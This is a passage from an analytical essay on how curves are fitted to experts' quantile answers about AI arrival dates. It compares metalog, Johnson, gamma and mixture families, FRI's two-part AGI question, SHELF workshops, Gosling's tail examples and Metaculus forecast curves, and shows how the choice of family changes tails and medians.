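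$$a_2>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|a_3|}{a_2} < 1.667$$

The ratio is 0.51 for the composite respondent. It is 2.29 for the answers 10, 11 and 100, so the metalog fails for them. When the dates are for 10%, 50% and 90%, the condition simplifies to requiring that, on a logarithmic scale, the longer of the two gaps between the dates is less than about five times the shorter. The answers 5, 20 and 150, which neither the gamma nor the generalised gamma could fit, meet this condition easily. But the metalog will often fail for somebody who thinks the event could come within a narrow window and otherwise may take a century.

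Analytica's documentation page *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution* ranks the family among the most versatile of all distributions. That is true of versions with more than three terms, but with three, a single ratio controls the whole shape on the logarithmic scale.

The software the team used has its own fallback. According to CRAN's *Metalog Distributions in R*, the package first solves the equations by ordinary least squares. If the result is invalid, it switches to a method that accepts only valid curves. For answers of 10, 11 and 100 years, no valid three-term curve on this scale comes within a year of all three, so the team's check would reject any curve the second method found.

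### The fallback families

The next family to try on the answers 10, 11 and 100 would be the Johnson distribution. Hadlock and Bickel introduced it in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, where they criticized the usual best-fitting curve for often missing the points an expert gave. Their distribution takes the expert's quantiles as its parameters, so it passes through those points without any fitting. The version for positive quantities starts from a lognormal, for which the logarithm of the date plotted against the normal quantile is a straight line, and bends that line just enough to meet the middle answer.

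The Johnson curve can bend sharply. When a respondent answers 10, 11 and 100 years, it gives less than a 1% chance in the first 9.9 years and then a 40% chance during the eleventh year. The answers do require that 40%, but the respondent may have meant only "about ten years, or else a very long time".

The Johnson distribution needs a symmetric set of probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. People who answered the fixed-years form chose their own probabilities, so the team skipped this step for them. In the other half of the sample, it should work for anyone whose three years differ and fall after the lower limit. It was needed only 18 times, so most of the remaining failures in that half probably came from people who entered the same year twice, or a year no later than the survey.

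The third family adds together three skew-normal curves, which are bell curves that lean to one side. Each curve has a location, a width, a lean and a weight, which makes twelve parameters. Eleven are free, because the weights must sum to one, but there are only three answers to fit. Infinitely many mixtures therefore fit the same person's answers perfectly, and the one the computer returns depends on where its search began. If someone gives 70% by 2100, one mixture might put the remaining 30% in the decade after 2100 and another might put it in the year 2300.

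The mixture failed on 303 of the 393 responses that reached it, which is odd because with that much freedom it ought to match almost anything. It is odder that the shifted lognormal, with only three parameters, then fitted 194 of those 303. The change of pass mark probably explains part of this. No continuous curve can have three different heights in 2050, so none can exactly match someone who names 2050 for 10%, 50% and 90%, but a very steep curve comes within a year of each answer. A shifted lognormal can also begin on a chosen date, which suits the quarter or more of the fixed-years half who answered 0% for 2024. In the remaining cases, the search for the mixture's twelve parameters may have got stuck.

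### Exact fits with different tails

The respondents who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, or 5, 20 and 150, can each have an exact fit from three of these families. The number of years until each curve reaches 99% is:

| Family | Answers of 5, 20 and 50 | Answers of 5, 20 and 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Metalog | 122 | 1,570 |
| Johnson | 85 | 1,050 |
| Shifted lognormal | 96 | 860 |
| Gamma (shape 1.5, scale 16.9) | 96 | 96 |

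The gamma distribution in the last row does not fit the second respondent's 90% answer. The other three distributions fit all of that respondent's answers but still differ by 700 years. They are much closer at points between a respondent's answers. For the first respondent, all three give a probability of 23% to 25% within 10 years and 76% to 78% within 35 years.

The late dates differ because the distributions' tails shrink at different rates. A metalog on the logarithm of time has a tail that shrinks slowly, as a power of the waiting time. The shifted lognormal's tail shrinks faster, and so does the Johnson's, since, as *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* points out, its semibounded version can only have a lognormal tail. A mixture of skew-normals has the thinnest tail. That follow-up paper adds a separate parameter for the tail, but someone still has to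 choose its value, and the three answers contain no information about it.

In the survey, two people's late tails may differ because one person's answers satisfied the metalog's condition and the other's didn't. If the same family were fitted to everyone's answers, every tail would share a known assumption. With several families, the number of people who leave, for example, a 5% chance that the event won't happen before 2300 depends partly on which family was fitted to each person's answers.

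Even with the metalog, the result depends on the date from which time is measured. The team set the lower limit at 0 without stating whether that means the survey year or the year 0 of the calendar. If an analyst takes logarithms of calendar years, the composite respondent's curve reaches 99% after 87 years instead of 122, and puts about 4% of the probability before the survey. The answers 5, 20 and 150 then fail the metalog's condition. The team's fitted curves for the fixed-probabilities half have a median of only 0.1% by 2025, which suggests that the team measured time from a date near the survey, at least for those curves.

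### Rounded answers, matched exactly

An exact fit treats "50 years" as exactly 50. Under the metalog, the 99% date depends on the three answers like this:

$$t_{99\%} \propto t_{10\%}^{\,0.24}\; t_{50\%}^{\,-1.56}\; t_{90\%}^{\,2.33}$$

If the composite respondent's 50 years could mean anything from 45 to 55, the 99% date is between 95 and 152 years away. The negative exponent on the median has the same odd effect as in the full-automation example. When a respondent becomes more sceptical and moves the 50% date from 20 years to 25, the curve reaches 99% sooner, after 86 years instead of 122.

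A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't follow every such change, and its misfit crudely smooths the answers. Adamczewski's interpolation-based curves also pass through every answer, so they share the weakness of following these changes. The formulas for all four families are published, though, so anyone can work out how a rounded answer affects each curve.

### A median in a 66-year gap

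The team's main comparison uses each person's 50% year. People in the fixed-probabilities half typed that year themselves. In the fixed-years half, the typical researcher gave 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, so the 50% year falls somewhere in the 66 years between, where there are no answers.

A straight line between the 25% and 70% answers reaches 50% in 2071. A metalog through 1%, 25% and 70% reaches it in 2058 when fitted to calendar years, or in 2052 if the distribution starts in 2023. The choice of curve moves the median by up to 19 years because the dates in the question were so far apart, even though interpolation is usually the safe part of curve fitting.

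The team found no significant difference between the 50% years from the two forms (p = 0.88), which would be surprising after the large gaps in the AI Impacts data. The averages of the fitted curves, for researchers and public together, suggest that the wording still mattered:

| Year | Fixed-years half | Fixed-probabilities half |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| 2034 | 37.6% | 28.3% |
| 2050 | 50.5% | 53.1% |
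| 2100 | 64.8% | 77.3% |
| 2200 | 73.4% | 88.3% |

The two curves cross near 2050 and differ almost everywhere else. People who filled in probabilities spread them over a far wider range of dates, and a test on medians can't detect a difference in spread. The original plan was to use Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare whole distributions and so are better at detecting such a difference. The team says it switched because the fixed-probabilities answers had extreme outliers. These rule out a t-test on the years, but they are less of a problem for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

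### Who drops out

The rule about the year 9999 removes some of the latest forecasts by design. People who typed years could not answer "never", so the closest they could get was an enormous number. Between the 50% and 90% questions, the number of usable answers falls from 244 to 239 among researchers and from 362 to 360 among the public. Apparently seven people gave ordinary dates for 10% and 50% and an enormous one for 90%. This left them with only two valid answers, so they had no fitted curve. AI Impacts used a placeholder for "never", which kept such people in the average.

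The 109 people whom no family could fit matter more, and the published figures indicate how their answers differed. In the fixed-years half, the raw answers for 2100 average 59.0% across both groups, while the fitted curves average 64.8%. Every accepted curve had to pass within a year, or within a percentage point, of the person's own answer for 2100, so the fitting itself can't have raised the average by nearly six points. The difference must come almost entirely from excluding the people who couldn't be fitted, whose answers for 2100 were lower on average.

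If the missing people had all answered 0% for 2100, about 56 of them would produce the gap. If all 109 came from this half, their answers would have to average about 31% to produce it. In either case, they were much more sceptical than the people who stayed in.

A sceptic who answers 0% for 2024, 2034 and 2100 has given three different years for the same quantile. No curve can come within a year of all three, so the fit fails the check. The mixture is checked on probabilities instead, so it could pass by placing all of its probability after 2100, but the search would have to find that solution without any information in the answers about how far after 2100 the probability should go.

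For 2100, the raw means of 61% for researchers and 58% for the public are therefore better to quote than the fitted 66% and 64%. The comparison of medians has the same gap, which is easy to fix. The team used a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the order of the 50% years, so a person who gives 0% for 2100 can be placed near the end of that order without fitting a curve.

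## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts that leave room for "never"

A survey can keep sceptics whose forecasts no curve fits by asking separately whether an event will happen and when. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this way between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's estimate of the year by which there is a 50% chance of agreement is 2050.

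### The panel and the question

LEAP has asked the same people a handful of forecasting questions roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three rounds: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public take the same surveys. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy, but nobody can score forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes for them.

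People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many who worry about AI risk, made up 28% of the experts who responded to the first round but 14% of those on the target list. Employees of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the target list. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for these differences, which hardly changes the results.

FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

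- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article describes the milestone more loosely, as the first year a commercial system beats "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks.

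Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this "if such a scenario occurs". Assuming it does occur, the median expert answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that it will occur before 2100, and a median year of 2047 if it does.

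Respondents forecast what panelists will say, so someone who expects AGI in 2045, and expects colleagues to argue for five years about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. Murphy and colleagues promise at least three years of surveys, so for a much later date, such as 2080, respondents also have to imagine who the panelists would be.

An earlier LEAP question of this type asked what percentage of panelists would choose a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of that scenario. But a respondent could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, criticises how FRI worded and interpreted the question.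 The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that agreement passes a fixed threshold.

### How doubt turns into a late date

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI ever arrives. If it does, the respondent's dates follow a gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 12 years, which puts half the probability in the first 20 years. In a fixed-years survey this person would answer about 8% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 37% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to those answers by squared error looks fine until the answers run out:

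| Years after the survey | Respondent's belief | Fitted gamma curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 18% |
| 50 | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 40% | 59% |
| 200 | 40% | 82% |

The fitted curve reaches 50% after about 75 years and 90% after more than 250, but the respondent has no 50% date because they think the event will probably never happen. Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic distributions would produce the same kind of error, because they all eventually rise to 100%. A flexible distribution that passes exactly through all three answers would too, if it also has to end at 100%.

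### Separating whether from when

The remedy is to multiply an ordinary curve by a constant:

$$F(t)=\pi\,G(t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the event ever happens, and $G$ is the CDF of its date if it does. $G$ rises to 100%, so $F$ levels off at $\pi$. The probability that the event never happens is $1-\pi$. Medical statisticians use the same idea in cure models, where some patients never relapse.

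The overall probability reaches a level $q$ in the year when $G$ reaches $q/\pi$. If $q$ is larger than $\pi$, there is no such year.

The formula also changes the hazard rate. A gamma curve with a shape above 1 has a hazard that only rises, but multiplying the curve by $\pi$ can make the hazard rise and then fall. For the respondent above, the chance per year peaks at about 1.4% after 14 years and falls to 0.3% after 50. As the years pass without AGI, this person should grow more confident that it will never arrive.

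In FRI's question, $\pi$ is only the probability of agreement before 2100, so the other 20% covers both "never" and "in 2100 or later". An expert who is certain that AGI will come eventually, but sees a 20% chance that it comes after 2099, answers 80%. An expert who thinks it will come this century or not at all, and gives "not at all" 20%, also answers 80%. The median expert's probability of "never" could therefore be anything from zero to 20%.

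With the 2100 meaning, the formula still works for any date before then. $G$ reaches 100% at the cut-off, and $F$ reaches 80%.

### From 2050 to about 2057

For a composite expert who gives all the median answers, $G$ reaches 50% in 2050, so the overall probability for that year is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when $G$ reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This must happen between 2050 and 2065, because $G$ reaches 75% in 2065.

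The exact year depends on the shape of $G$. One simple choice joins the answers with straight lines, starting from zero in 2026 and ending at 100% in 2100. Another is a beta curve stretched over the same period and fitted to the three dates:

| Overall probability | $G$ must reach | Straight lines | Beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31.25% | 2042 | 2042 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 2058 | 2057 |
| 75% | 93.75% | 2091 | 2082 |
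| 90% | more than 100% | not before 2100 | not before 2100 |

Both shapes put the overall 50% year at 2057 or 2058. They agree closely because that date lies between two of the expert's answers. Their 75% years are nine years apart because the expert's last answer was for 2065, leaving no answers to guide the curve over the remaining 35 years.

FRI's article doesn't give the superforecasters' 25% and 75% years. If their spread is similar in proportion to the wait, their overall 50% year is about 2053, compared with 2047 in the article.

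FRI's closest counterpart to the 2042 date from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey is about 2057, a gap of fifteen years. Comparing 2042 with FRI's 2050 would give a gap of only eight years, but 2050 is a conditional median, while the published AI Impacts dates come from curves that rise to 100%. FRI's milestone also differs in that it excludes physical work, which should make it arrive earlier, but requires most of the panel to agree.

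AI Impacts' condition is easy to confuse with FRI's. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives an aggregate forecast of 36.6 years to HLMI, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Under that assumption, respondents may still think HLMI will never happen because the problem is too hard. FRI's condition is that the event itself happens, which rules out "never" for any reason.

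### Two medians that may come from different people

The calculation above treats 80% and 2050 as one person's answers, and perhaps no panelist gave both. Take three experts:

| Expert | Probability before 2100 | 50% year if it happens | Overall 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 2040 | Just after 2040 |
| B | 80% | 2070 | Some years after 2070 |
| C | 30% | 2050 | Not before 2100 |

The median probability is 80% and the median conditional year is 2050, just as in the panel. The middle overall date is B's, well past 2057. If A had instead said 2050, B 2035 and C 2060, both medians would be unchanged, but the middle overall date would be A's, just after 2050.

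FRI holds the individual answers and could settle this by calculating each person's overall 50% year, ranking "not before 2100" after every date, and reporting the median. For anyone whose probability is at least two thirds, the overall 50% year is no later than their own 75% year. Otherwise, it falls between their 75% year and 2100, or doesn't exist.

To average the curves instead of the dates, an analyst would use

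$$\bar F(t)=\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j\,G_j(t)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of expert $j$. C's dates then count for less than a third as much as A's, which seems right, because C thinks the event unlikely. In a median of conditional years, C's 2050 counts as much as anybody's. A panelist who gives AGI a 2% chance still has to name a year for it, and that year has as much influence on the published 2050 as a firm believer's.

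### From three quantiles to a group distribution

Murphy and colleagues describe how FRI turns individual answers into a distribution for the whole panel. Their paper covers the first three rounds, before the AGI question was added, and FRI's headline AGI figures are medians, which can be calculated without this method. But this is the panel's standard method, and for most questions about quantities it starts from three answers, the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

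An analyst first picks a family of distributions based on the quantity's limits, using the beta for a quantity with both a lower and an upper limit, such as a percentage, and the gamma for a quantity with only one, such as an amount of money. A date that must fall between the survey and 2100 has two limits, so by this rule $G$ in the AGI question would be a beta curve, like the one in the table above.

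The computer then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(q_i-Q(p_i;\theta)\right)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the respondent's answer for probability $p_i$, and $Q$ is the quantile that the curve gives for the same probability. The gaps here are in the units of the answer, such as dollars or years, whereas AI Impacts measures gaps in probability. A miss in the highest answer can therefore count heavily, though a 75% quantile is usually a less extreme number than a 90% one.

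Next, the analyst mixes all the fitted curves, using the same weights that correct for who responded, and draws random samples from the mixture to find its quantiles.

Half of each person's probability lies outside the 25%–75% range, so half of every curve comes from the two distribution families. Murphy and colleagues warn that results "might be less reliable in the tails". The appendix does not treat the tails separately or report a second fit with another family.

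The missing check matters for one of the paper's main findings, that individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation in forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%. These are shares of variance, which depends heavily on extreme values. If a respondent gives quantiles of 13, 24 and 39 for a quantity with no upper limit, the closest gamma curve has a standard deviation of about 21 and the closest lognormal about 29, so the lognormal's variance is nearly twice as large. If every respondent were like this one and the split were even with the gamma, switching to the lognormal would raise the share from individual uncertainty to almost two thirds.

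To their credit, Murphy and colleagues publish two measures of spread that need no curve, and they give the reliance on fitted tails as the reason. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the three look like this:

| Measure | Range | Needs a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3%–34.6% | Yes |
| Middle half of the experts' own medians | 9%–30% | No |
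| Median 25% answer to median 75% answer | 9%–28% | No |

The pooled range is the widest because it contains both uncertainty and disagreement. The last range has the same weakness as the AGI medians, since its two ends may come from different people. Murphy and colleagues caution against reading it as an ordinary confidence interval. They also cite earlier research showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts isn't well calibrated. The pooled curve is therefore more useful as a description of the panel's opinions than as a forecast.

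### Other ways to record "never"

The "never" box in the poll by Müller and Bostrom recorded more than a count of sceptics. Someone who ticks it for 90% but gives a date for 50% has said that the event's total probability is at least 50% and less than 90%. The results on the website of PT-AI, a conference whose participants formed one of the four groups in the poll, show 2 people ticking it for 10%, besides the 7 for 50% and the 28 for 90%. If those who ticked it at a lower probability also ticked it at the higher ones, the 170 respondents divide up as follows:

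| Probability that HLMI ever arrives | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2 |
| 10% to under 50% | 5 |
| 50% to under 90% | 21 |
| 90% or more | 142 |

This is a rough distribution of $\pi$, collected with little effort. An analyst could use it to limit the height of each person's curve, though the exact height would remain a guess. The poll accepted dates up to the year 5000, so it comes much closer to measuring the probability of "never" than a question that stops at 2100. Some of the 20% that LEAP's median expert leaves over probably belongs to later dates rather than to "never".

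The 2023 AI Impacts survey had no box for "never". When respondents typed "never", AI Impacts replaced the answer with an enormous placeholder number, which loses this information. Respondents who got the form that asked for probabilities by fixed years could express doubt only by giving low probabilities.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* collected separate estimates of the probability of "never" but left them out of the fitting, along with the most distant years. It could have used the "never" estimates to set the ceiling for each person's curve.

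### Does splitting the question bias the answers?

The wording of a timeline question can move the median answer by decades, so a two-part question may well have a framing effect too. Asking first whether AGI will arrive at all encourages respondents to think of reasons why it won't. The year 2100 may also be an anchor, since somebody who hadn't considered the next century might take it as a hint about which dates are reasonable. Respondents may also choose 80% because it is a round number that means "probably".

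Some evidence suggests that LEAP's wording has mattered before. A commenter on titotal's post argues that the baseline in the three-scenario question was already more optimistic about AI than several outside forecasts, and that panelists might have given slower forecasts if FRI had asked differently. The commenter infers this from comparisons with those outside forecasts, not from an experiment.

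AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked about human-level AI in three different ways to reduce the noise from unknown framing biases. FRI could do something similar by giving half the panel the two-part question and asking the other half directly how likely agreement is by 2050. If the wording makes no difference, each person's direct answer should resemble the product of the two parts, or about 40% for the composite expert. FRI's article on the AGI question reports no such test.

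If the wording shifted $\pi$ by ten percentage points, it moved the composite expert's overall 50% year by about five years. With $\pi$ at 80%, that year is 2057 or 2058. It should have been about 2053 if the wording lowered $\pi$ from 90%, or about 2063 if the wording raised $\pi$ from 70%. By comparison, the two forms of the HLMI question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave dates 17 years apart.

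A bias in the conditional dates would carry over almost one for one, and readers can't correct for it without the experiment. Still, asking a single question doesn't avoid the issue, because fitting a gamma curve to the answers sets $\pi$ to 100% for everyone, including respondents who would have said 40% if asked.

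## The Sheffield method and forecasting platforms: showing experts their fitted curve

In workshops that follow the Sheffield method, a facilitator fits curves to the experts' judgments, shows them the curves, and tells them what the curves imply. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys don't see their fitted curves. On the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters shape the curve themselves.

### A Sheffield workshop, step by step

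Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, at the University of Sheffield. It consists of written procedures and a software package for turning experts' judgements into probability distributions.

The study *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* used SHELF to assess a home urine test for people with a chronic lung disease. The organisers first collected the available data in a dossier for the experts and trained them in probability. The organisers then asked for a low value, a high value and a best estimate, in that order, so that the best estimate would not pull the other two towards it. When the experts disagreed, they discussed their reasons and tried to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

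*SHELF overview*, a guide to the software, has an example in which two experts reach such an agreement about an unnamed quantity between 0 and 100. They put the 25% quantile at 25, the median at 30 and the 75% quantile at 40. The software fits several families by least squares and calculates quantiles that the experts never gave. *SHELF overview* lists these among others:

| Family | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
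|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.5 | 50.4 |
| Beta | 15.2 | about 51 |
| Gamma | 16.2 | 53.2 |
| Lognormal | 17.3 | 55.3 |
| Log Student t | 14.8 | 64.1 |

The log Student t, a lognormal with heavier tails, fits the three judgements best. *Getting Started with SHELF* suggests that the facilitator may prefer the beta, because it stays between 0 and 100. The published quantiles imply that the log Student t puts 1% to 2% of its probability on impossible values above 100. But the beta fits less well. It puts about 28%, 46% and 77% of its probability below the three values the experts named, instead of 25%, 50% and 75%.

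The facilitator now reads the beta's outer quantiles back to the experts: "Under this curve, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the value is above 51. Does that seem right?" If they think a value in the sixties is quite possible, they can revise the 75% quantile or add a judgement about high values, and the facilitator refits the curve. Their answer matters because the chance of a value above 64 is 1 in 20 under the log Student t but about 1 in 300 under the beta.

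### Three curves through the same quartiles

Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, shows how little three judgements constrain the tails. In his example, an expert's median and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) match those of a normal distribution. A Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, passes through the same three points exactly, as does a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still.

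Suppose the median is 100 and the quartiles are 90 and 110. The three curves then imply the following:

| | Normal | Student t (5 degrees of freedom) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds quantile | 106.4 | 106.3 | 105.8 |
| 90% quantile | 119.0 | 120.3 | 130.8 |
| 95% quantile | 124.4 | 127.7 | 163.1 |
| 99% quantile | 134.5 | 146.3 | 418.2 |
| Chance of a value above 150 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 16 |

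Gosling recommends showing experts what the fitted distribution implies, such as its tertiles (the one-third and two-thirds quantiles). Here the tertiles would not help to choose between the curves, because the upper ones differ by less than one unit. An expert could agree that 106 looks right without having judged the tails.

A better question is "Which value has only a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded?" An answer near 140 rules out the Cauchy, but it does not settle the choice between the normal and the Student t, because few people can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 40 chance. The Student t curve has its 1 in 40 point at 135, almost exactly where the normal has its 1 in 100 point. An expert who believes the Student t curve but mistakenly gives its 1 in 40 point would therefore appear to confirm the normal.

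Even when experts give more quantiles, many different curves can fit their answers. Gosling adds the 10% and 90% quantiles, then allows for an error of 2.5 percentage points in each probability and a small error in each value. He finds that practically any symmetric curve with a single peak could still fit. For instance, a Cauchy curve with quartiles at 92 and 108 stays within those errors at all five points, and its 99% quantile is above 350.

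Gosling suspects that the tails often make little difference to an analysis, but they matter when there are no data or when the data are far from what the expert expected. For advanced AI, there are no data on the arrival date that could correct a bad tail in a forecast.

### Fewer numbers, or different ones

The urine-test study also compared two ways of fitting beta curves to an expert's judgements. One used the low value, the best estimate and the high value. The other used only the high value and the best estimate, which was treated as the peak of the curve. Asking for two judgements instead of three would allow a shorter session.

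The second method gave wider 95% intervals for all six of the study's results. Its interval for the proportion of patients whose flare-up goes untreated without the test was 13.0% to 28.7%, compared with 16.6% to 23.9% when all three numbers were used.

One of the experts' judgements suggests how leaving the low value out of the fit can widen a curve. The experts thought hospital doctors would admit 70% of patients referred with a real flare-up, with a low value of 65% and a high value of 95%. A beta curve that peaks at 70% cannot have its 95% quantile as high as 95%. The formula's only solution is a flat line from 0 to 100%, which gives a 65% chance to values below the experts' low value. Showing the experts that 65% chance would expose the problem immediately.

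The organisers also asked the experts for values that the truth was "unlikely" to fall below or above, and entered the answers as the 5% and 95% quantiles, although the experts never stated those percentages. An expert who uses "unlikely" for a 1 in 10 chance would get a curve that is too narrow, and could notice this when the facilitator reads back the probabilities. The organisers held a second meeting with the experts to validate the final model, including its uncertainty distributions.

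Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, proposes asking for something other than quantiles. The expert names example values and rates how plausible each one is, and the analyst fits a density to those ratings by minimising

$$\sum_i \left(f(x_i;\theta)-z_i\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is an example value, $z_i$ is its stated plausibility and $f$ is the density. Applied to a timeline, this might mean naming 2035, 2050 and 2090 and saying that 2050 is twice as plausible as 2090. An extension of the method lets experts use any scale for plausibility, as long as they use it consistently.

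The usual objection is that people find it hard to judge probabilities and harder to judge densities. Pitcan answers by calculating how inaccurate the ratings can be before an analyst would do better to ignore them and use only the example values. For the families he studies, the limit is a relative error of roughly 60%. This suggests that rough ratings can help estimate the parameters of a known family, but the analyst still has to choose the family. In the example with quartiles of 90 and 110, a value of 150 is 1/48 as plausible as 100 under the Student t and 1/26 as plausible under the Cauchy. An expert whose ratings can be wrong by a factor of two could not reliably tell the two distributions apart.

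Extreme examples don't solve this either. In Pitcan's simplest model, ratings far out in the tail have almost no error, so the best examples to ask about are absurdly remote. He rejects that conclusion because an expert has no useful opinion about how plausible something is if they consider it impossible. Once he adds a minimum error to every rating, the best examples for a normal curve are between about 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations from its centre.

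### Shaping a curve on Metaculus

Metaculus asks thousands of people to forecast events and scores their forecasts when the outcome is known. Its *Me-calculus* (2016) introduced questions about dates and quantities that users answer by defining a whole distribution. They drag a slider to move, widen or narrow a bell curve on the screen.

Metaculus' first curves were normal distributions. Its *Numerical question updates* describes the change to logistic curves, which was made partly because their tails are "slightly less punishing" for a forecaster who turns out to be badly wrong. A logistic curve with quartiles at 90 and 110 has its 99% quantile at about 142, between those of the normal and the Student t in the earlier example.

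A single logistic curve is symmetric and has one peak. Metaculus' *New feature* explains that forecasters sometimes needed fatter tails, or wanted to put most of their probability at opposite ends of the range, and that one curve made this very difficult. The site therefore let them combine several. Leaving aside adjustments at the ends of the scale, the combined CDF is

$$F(t)=\sum_k \frac{w_k}{1+e^{-(t-m_k)/s_k}}$$

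where $m_k$ is the centre of curve $k$, $s_k$ sets its width and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Metaculus gives the maximum as five curves in its general FAQ, while the Metaculus guide to forecasting says four.

The forecaster can switch between the density and the CDF, and point at any date to see the probability that the event happens by then. A table shows the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. These displays automate much of the facilitator's work, but the forecaster has to think of checking the tails. Gosling's curves share the same three quantiles, so someone who looked only at the table could not tell them apart.

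### Probability beyond the last date

Every Metaculus date question has a scale with a first and a last date. If the upper end is closed, all the probability must fall before the last date, but if it is open, forecasters can assign some probability to later dates. The Metaculus guide for question writers recommends an open end whenever there is even a small chance of an outcome outside the range.

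Under the original rules, any outcome after the last date earned the same points, so forecasters could treat that region as "never". But they couldn't set its probability directly. That probability was the part of the logistic curve past the last date, so it depended on the distribution family.

This was a serious restriction. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives AGI a 50% chance by 2057 and a 20% chance of coming after 2100 or never. On a linear scale of years, the single logistic curve that fits both puts 27% of its probability before 2026. With several curves, the forecaster can centre one on the middle of the century, place another past the end of the scale, and weight the second so that about 20% of the total probability lies beyond 2100. Like the AGI question put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, this separates "whether" from "when" but does not distinguish AGI arriving in 2101 from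 AGI never arriving.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* states that the site neither defines nor collects a density outside the scale. If the event has not happened by the last date, the site scores only the total probability beyond it, as it would the answer to a yes/no question, so there is no tail to extrapolate. A forecaster who gives full automation of labour a 60% chance of arriving after 2100 has no median on a scale that ends in 2100, whereas the AI Impacts method would calculate one from the fitted curve.

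Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to each forecast's density inside the scale so that no outcome can produce an infinitely bad score. According to its API documentation, the site stores a standard forecast as 201 points on the CDF, each at least 0.005 percentage points higher than the last. Over 200 steps, this spreads at least 1% of the probability evenly across the scale. If the upper end is open, at least 0.1% must also lie beyond the last date. A very small probability on Metaculus may therefore reflect these rules more than the forecaster's opinion.

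Other sites give forecasters more direct control. On the Swift Centre's platform, a forecaster starts with a logistic curve but can switch to drawing one freehand, and can type in the percentage beyond each end of the curve.

### Does feedback improve the answers?

There is little direct evidence that showing experts their fitted curve makes their forecasts more accurate. Gosling recommends this feedback without testing it, and warns that it can't give experts precision they don't have. The SHELF guide demonstrates how to produce the feedback, but doesn't show that the revised curve is more accurate than the first.

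Research on graphical input offers indirect support. Pitcan cites work by Goldstein and Rothschild with online participants. Statistics calculated from a whole distribution that people built in a graphical display of frequencies were more accurate than statistics people gave directly. *The performance comparison paper* reports an experiment in which 372 online participants each used one of four interfaces to copy a target distribution within a time limit. A click-and-drag interface was the most accurate. This experiment mainly tested how well people could use the controls, since copying a visible shape is much easier than working out one's own beliefs about 2080.

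Feedback should at least catch plain contradictions. The respondent who said HLMI was 90% likely within 150 years, but got a gamma curve that gave only a 1 in 2,000 chance of a longer wait, would surely have objected. Many of the 196 people whose inconsistent answers Grace and colleagues discarded might have corrected them after seeing a graph that sloped downwards.

Feedback is less clearly useful when the respondent has no settled opinion. For the respondent who gave full automation of labour a 2% and then a 10% chance, the Weibull and lognormal medians are 87 years apart. A facilitator could ask which median seems closer to the respondent's view, but the respondent might invent an answer.

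The display can also influence people. Pitcan cites research which found that the choice of visualisation can affect how even experienced Bayesian statisticians set a distribution. Metaculus hides the community's forecast when a question opens because early forecasts might bias later ones. An expert has similar reasons to defer to a smooth curve calculated by a computer and presented by a statistician. In a workshop, experts also influence one another. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) lists domination by a few vocal experts, deference to senior colleagues and group-think among the risks of the Sheffield method.

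A facilitator can reduce this risk by asking for the expert's own 99% quantile before showing the one from the fitted curve. Showing several families together also helps, because the expert can see that the fit is not unique. SHELF makes this easy for a single expert. According to Oakley's notes in the code, its feedback function then covers every suitable family, but with several experts it covers only one family for each.

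### Feedback in a survey of thousands

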